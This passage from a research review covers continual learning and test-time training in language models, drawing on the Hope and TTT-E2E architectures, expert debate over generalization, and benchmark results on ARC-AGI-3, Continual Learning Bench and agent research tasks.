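Each block adds up its gradients and applies them only after a set number of tokens. With intervals of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, three blocks would update 100 times, 10 times and once over 10,000 tokens. When new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions, the slower levels also set the starting weights of the faster ones, so lost knowledge can return. This design delays forgetting but cannot rule it out, because the slow blocks also change and have limited capacity.

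Hope, the model built on these ideas, combines a continuum memory with a self-modifying version of Titans. Titans uses frozen weights to turn each token into a key and a value, whereas Hope uses small networks that keep training as the model reads, partly on targets they generate themselves. Other such networks set the step size and decay rate. Hope can therefore adjust how it memorizes as well as what it stores. This self-modification contributed more to ordinary language modeling than the continuum memory did. Removing the continuum memory raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from 12.2 to 13.0, while freezing the network that produces values raised it to 13.9.

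The table gives the scores, in percent, that Behrouz and colleagues reported for models trained from scratch. The first two rows are averages over eight language and common-sense tests, and the other rows are scores on needle tests with 16,000 tokens of text.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense, 760 million weights | 50.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Language and common sense, 1.3 billion weights | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
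| Finding a hidden number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Finding a long random identifier | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| Finding the right item among several similar ones | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Hope beat Titans in every row, but the transformer was far better at finding exact details and won five of the six needle tests at this length. Learned memory has the advantage on inputs too long for attention. On BABILong, Hope held its performance up to 10 million tokens, whereas large commercial and open models failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. Hope had been fine-tuned for the benchmark, and the researchers warn that all the small models, including Hope, can do much worse without it.

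For its continual-learning tests, "Nested Learning" converted existing Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights by turning their feedforward layers into a continuum memory and training them on another 15 billion tokens. In one group of tests, the models had to sort short texts into categories, with new categories added over time. Hope was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, a system with a separate external learner, and the same Llama models using only in-context learning.

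In the most informative test, the model had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English from material in its input. When it learned one language after the other, the version with in-context learning alone lost nearly all its gains. Adding levels of memory reduced the loss, and with three extra levels Hope almost matched the scores that in-context learning achieved on each language separately. This is evidence of both learning and retention on a demanding task, but it covers only two languages, and the researchers selected and ordered the material.

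### How researchers received Nested Learning

Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) wrote in Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, that the approach could "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper concludes more cautiously that Hope reduced forgetting on the tasks tested but that the problem remains unsolved in general, because a network with limited capacity must discard some things to make room for others.

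Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that "the idea was already around" and that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu pointed out that people still have to feed such systems neatly packaged data. A system that learned as people do would collect its own data, work out what problem it faced, and add new knowledge without losing the old. When several parts learn at once, it may also be hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

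Liu is right that the ingredients are old. Researchers proposed networks with fast and slow weights in the 1980s, and Behrouz and colleagues cite that work. They base their claim of novelty on the common framework and on letting designers choose the number of levels. The translation results support the second part, since each added level helped. The results don't address Liu's other point, because the test measured how much the models forgot.

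When asked how far the work goes toward continual learning, Ali Behrouz, the lead author of both papers, said it might be enough, "but I doubt that". The publication Transformer noted that Google had not tested whether Hope could learn new skills in real-world settings. It also quoted the roboticist Chris Paxton, who thought Hope was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks".

Independent evidence is still limited. In *HOPE*, the developer smallhours19 describes an unofficial 2026 reproduction with 30.6 million parameters and states that no official code or weights exist. The model read raw bytes instead of words. It could use information planted 6,600 bytes earlier, and its predictions stayed fairly stable on inputs four times as long as those it had trained on. The mechanism therefore works at a small scale outside Google, but the reproduction did not repeat the continual-learning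 tests and needed stabilizing measures that the original paper does not mention.

### Training on the next token

Titans and Hope train their memories to match keys with values, which is only indirectly related to a language model's task of predicting the next token. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) train on that task directly. Their model, TTT-E2E, attends only to the most recent 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient descent step on its errors in predicting them. Only feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks change, and each of these blocks also has a second, frozen feedforward layer to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

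The starting weights W₀ must predict well after they have been updated, whereas ordinary pretraining optimizes weights to predict well as they are. The researchers therefore used meta-learning. During training, they had the model update its weights as it read each sample text, measured its loss along the way, and adjusted W₀ to reduce that loss. In a small demonstration, updating an ordinarily trained model barely helped, while updating a meta-learned one brought it close to the performance of full attention.

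The training target also affected the loss. In models with 760 million weights, a memory trained on keys and values lowered the loss from 2.827 to 2.818. TTT-E2E lowered it to 2.805, which is a drop of about 2% in perplexity and more than twice the effect of the key-value memory.

With 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than a transformer with full attention at every input length tested, up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, it also processed the input 2.7 times as fast. Rival recurrent designs fell behind full attention as the inputs grew. But most of TTT-E2E's advantage in loss came from the early part of each text. It was already ahead during the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so that part of the advantage must come from the meta-learned starting weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that these weights can specialize in the text immediately ahead, because later updates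 will prepare the model for the rest. The updates let the model keep up with full attention over a long text while using less computation.

These models do not preserve exact details. In needle tests at 128,000 tokens, full attention found a hidden pass-key 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%. A model with the same short attention window and no memory updates scored 7%. A key-value memory related to the one in Titans scored 1%, though it was not Titans itself and its training differed. The researchers attribute this to compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant, such as the pass-key. Meta-learning also made TTT-E2E 3.4 times as slow to train as a standard transformer at 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pretraining.

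A follow-up from June 2026 avoids much of this cost by starting from existing models. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, took four open models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights and kept their full attention. After some further training, the model reads a prompt once and then calculates a correction ΔW to certain feedforward weights W by minimizing

Σₜ ‖vₜ − (W + ΔW) zₜ‖² + λ ‖ΔW‖²

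Here zₜ is the layer's internal activity at token t, and vₜ is a target computed from the same layer's state at the next token. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the correction small. The formula can be solved exactly, so the model doesn't need a series of gradient steps. It answers with the corrected weights and then restores the original weights.

On RULER, a collection of long-input tests that includes needle tasks, scores rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points for all four models. On questions about real long documents, scores rose by 5.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Mistral 7B, while scores on general knowledge and common sense stayed about the same. An earlier method with a different target did not improve RULER scores under the same conditions. Ouyang and colleagues showed that a temporary weight update can help even when attention can already access the whole text. As with per-task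 TTT, the update does not carry over to the next prompt.

### Evidence on unfamiliar problems

Behrouz and colleagues argued that networks that memorize their training data tend to do worse on new data, and that Titans should generalize better because it learns how to memorize and stores details only as it reads them. This is plausible, but their benchmarks mostly measured recall and prediction on familiar kinds of text.

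Tandon and colleagues class Titans and Nested Learning as methods for longer memory, and per-task TTT as a method for better generalization. They also reject the common view that training on sequences is only memorization, because their model learns whatever helps it predict the text. Its low loss on books is consistent with this and suggests it adapts to a document's subject or style, but those books came from the same collection as the training books.

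Hope's one result that goes beyond memory is a score of 100% on six kinds of symbol-sequence problem, such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A transformer failed three of them, but an LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997 with frozen weights, also scored 100%. Recurrence therefore lets a network follow rules that a transformer handles badly, even without learning during use.

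The two Google papers and the two on next-token training report no results on ARC-AGI. The "ARC" scores in the Google papers come from an unrelated set of school science questions. None of the four papers measures whether a model that has learned one subject while reading needs fewer examples to learn the next.

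## The dispute over whether these methods fix generalization, 2025 to 2026

The public argument over continual learning began before anyone had run such a test. In June 2025, Patel wrote in a blog post that language models' inability to learn on the job is a "huge huge problem", as Transformer reported. A child learning the saxophone plays a note, listens and adjusts. Patel compared teaching a language model to sending the student away after one attempt and giving written notes on what went wrong to a new student who has never played. Patel doubted that any set of notes could produce a saxophonist that way. Patel also observed that a model helping to write an essay starts making good suggestions after a few corrected paragraphs, but loses that understanding when the session ends.

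Ryan Greenblatt, who had used GPT-4o to solve ARC puzzles, replied that ordinary reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing whether something went well and adjusting. He thought models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each update, but he saw both as differences of degree. If he is right, Patel's bottleneck is partly a matter of how many examples a model needs, which is a question about generalization.

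In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He described two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first. He accepted that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He inferred that people may have a better way of learning.

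In Sutskever's account, continual learning is how a good learner acquires further skills, so adding it to a poor learner would not make that learner good. He said that people know far less than a pretrained model and instead "rely on continual learning." In his view, a superintelligent system might start out like a gifted 15-year-old and then learn to be a programmer or a doctor through trial and error.

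Sutskever said he had ideas about the missing principle but declined to discuss them. He supported the diagnosis with analogies and everyday failures, such as a model that fixes one bug by bringing back another. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving one of them, the cycle double cover conjecture. These results are hard to reconcile with the comparison of models to students who only memorize techniques, although they don't show how much training the models needed.

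Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, reject the way others frame the problem. "All learning is continual", Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode about their company, Oak Lab. Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its approximations. This is a good reason to expect a frozen model to go out of date, but it does not show that the corrections must happen in the weights, or that a model that makes them will need few examples. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the published experiments with that algorithm showed lasting plasticity rather than retention of old tasks.

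Researchers at Anthropic have been more optimistic about current methods. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", as quoted in Transformer. Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects scale alone to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

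In-context learning is the best precedent for Lambert's view. OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020, and several companies now offer models that accept one to two million tokens of input. Shibhansh Dohare, who led the work on loss of plasticity, told Transformer that many people who post about AI are "just thinking of LLMs", and that a robot may encounter a far wider range of situations. Patel drew a different lesson in a later essay, noting that GPT-3 showed in-context learning was powerful, but developers are still improving it years later. Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning within about a year, but expected human-level ability to take another five to ten years.

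### Whether retention and generalization can be separated

In the interview with Sutskever, Patel divided the generalization problem into two questions. The first is why models need so much more data than people, and the second is why they are so hard to teach without a purpose-built reward for each lesson. Patel linked only the second to continual learning. Solving one problem may not help with the other. For example, a translation model might learn Estonian without forgetting Finnish but still need just as many sentence pairs to do it.

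That example assumes that knowing Finnish doesn't help someone learn Estonian, but people rarely learn that way. Sutskever cites the observation that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, and adds that they could already recognize cars at age five. Someone who forgot everything each night would need much longer. Retention would produce generalization if every task halved the number of examples needed for the next. A system that needed 1,000 examples for the first task would then need only about one for the eleventh.

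But accumulated experience cannot be the whole explanation. Pretraining gives a model vastly more data than a 15-year-old has encountered, yet Sutskever points out that the 15-year-old knows things "much more deeply" and avoids mistakes that models make. The disagreement is therefore about whether experience with earlier tasks reduces what a system needs for later ones. To test this, researchers have to compare the same system with and without that earlier experience.

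### Adaptation within a game: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces ARC's static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. Scoring is based on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline, so winning in more actions gives a lower score. People can solve every game. Early AI scores were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

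Part of the difficulty came from the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and keeps during the test. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to use "compaction", which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. The model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

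In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model on the semi-private games. The standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
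| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noticed that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state. Using more reasoning usually lowered the total cost because the model finished in fewer moves. Faisal reported in December that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the provider adapter.

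These scores are the clearest evidence that a model can adapt to unfamiliar rules without changing its weights. They also count against Sutskever's general claim, at least for this kind of game, since GPT-6 Astra needed less interaction than most people to learn the rules. But they support the view that memory and generalization are hard to separate. With the same weights, the model played much worse when it lost its earlier reasoning, and someone who saw only the standard score could easily have mistaken a memory problem for an inability to generalize.

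OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings, so the overall scores don't show how much each contributed. The adapter also stores reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read, which makes it hard to check what the model carries from one move to the next. The difference in harnesses also makes it harder to compare models from different companies. The Decoder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% in OpenAI's harness with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and quoted Chollet as acknowledging "a potential parity issue". Chollet considers different settings acceptable if testers report them along with the cost. But a setting can suit some models better than others. When Epoch AI tested repeated playthroughs of one game, it found that only the Claude Fable models benefited significantly from keeping more of their history before compaction.

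ARC-AGI-3 also counts only the actions a model takes during the test, not any practice it had with similar games in training, so efficient play does not show that a model learns efficiently from scratch. The standard harness keeps notes only for the length of one game, so its scores do not show whether playing one game helps with the next.

ARC Prize's open *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* bars internet access during the test and requires winners to publish their code. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. ARC Prize described an earlier Tufa Labs entry, which led the contest in June. That entry used an open model with 27 billion weights, which played by writing and running Python code, revising its approach after seeing the result of each action. It dropped its oldest messages so that it could keep going indefinitely. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt the model and attributed its gains to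 better base models and the use of images. The second- and third-placed entries showed pictures of the board to another open model, which kept a running set of reflections on the game. ARC Prize's descriptions of these three entries mention no weight updates, though the December winner may have worked differently.

Other developers have tried to make agents improve as they play. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills after reviewing its play. The system scored 20.54% on the public games, compared with 8.25% for another self-updating agent that used the same model and cost seven times as much. One agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which its developers claim carries "continual-learning weights" from game to game, scored 63.1% on the public games. Without a run of the same agent with its weights held fixed, it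 is unclear how much those weights added to the score.

### Learning across tasks

Continual Learning Bench, the six-domain benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, makes the comparison that ARC-AGI-3 lacks. From a run with accumulated experience (stateful) and one without it (stateless), it calculates

gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

If experience raises a system's score from 0.40 to 0.55 and the maximum is 1.0, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. Rising from 0.80 to 0.95 would be a gain of 75%, because the score could have risen by only 0.20.

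The best result came from leaving the whole history in the model's input. The table compares this method with more elaborate ones that used the same model. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that summarize long histories, and Mem0, like ACE, is a dedicated memory system.

| Model | Gain with full history in input | Gain with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | Claude Code 23.9%, notepad 18.2% |
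| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6%, notepad 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | notepad 9.4% |

Plain in-context learning beat most of the alternatives, but the order at the top is uncertain. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 with full history was 9.1 points. In July, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history was tied with Claude Code at 24.1% on the public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues posted. The study did not test any Claude Fable model.

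Gains also varied widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales prediction and 43.6% on the database questions. The top-ranked system improved little at poker, at changing a codebase or at drawing conclusions from medical cohort studies. In the cohort task, misleading correlations appear to have led every system away from the intended pattern.

Several tasks change partway through, for example when the database is reorganized. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after each change, before the system had received any feedback on the new version. They call this gain stability, but it also bears on generalization because it tests whether old knowledge helps after the task changes. GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no such gain, and most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same version of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the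 most stable system, although it adapted less well to new information. Compressing experience into notes may therefore help a system carry lessons over, but lose details it needs in the short term.

Asawa and colleagues hope other researchers will contribute methods that update weights, which the benchmark still lacks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also lacks such methods. It tests whether AI agents get better at machine-learning research as they do more of it. The agents worked through sequences of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use at different stations, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of the agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, while another started fresh. The paper also describes a related benchmark, AgentCL, which uses controlled sequences of coding, research and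 reasoning tasks to test memory and the combination of earlier skills.

To measure speed, the researchers averaged the score of the best solution so far across the full 30 minutes allowed. A solution worth 80 points earns 64 if it appears after 6 minutes and 40 if it appears after 15. The table gives the average advantage, in points, of the agents that kept their past work.

| Agent's model | Speed | Quality of the final solution |
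|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made all five agents faster, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. The experienced agents led by 24.0 points on average a quarter of the way through the time allowed, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. Much of the speed advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner. Kimi K3 reached its first 9.2 minutes sooner, which by itself is worth about 22 points for solutions of its usual quality. When Qin and colleagues measured time from the first working solution and subtracted that solution's score, the advantage disappeared for every agent. The smaller speed gains may also be partly noise. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs, and in the only comparison that the researchers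 repeated three times, GPT-5.6 Sol's speed gain varied by up to 7.14 points, more than the gain itself.

The agents showed some sign of benefiting from accumulated experience, as people seem to. On artificial problems designed to share a hidden structure, four of the five agents had a larger speed advantage on every later problem than on the first. To isolate what the agents had learned, a second experiment started each agent fresh on every problem but gave it short written lessons, either from earlier problems in the same sequence or from an unrelated one. Relevant lessons improved the first solution of three agents by 2.6 to 5.9 points but made the same three slower overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. Final quality either hardly changed or got worse. In some runs, a very specific lesson kept an agent using a weaker type of model. Qin and colleagues conclude that retaining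 experience and using it well are separate abilities.

These results do not confirm Douglas's prediction for 2026. The best systems in both studies learned from experience, but in one study they achieved a quarter of the available improvement, and in the other they mostly saved time. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, which may do better. Douglas does not specify in the quoted remark whether a "satisfying" solution has to involve weight updates. If it does not, GPT-6 Astra's learning on ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to such a solution, although ARC Prize tested that learning only within individual games.
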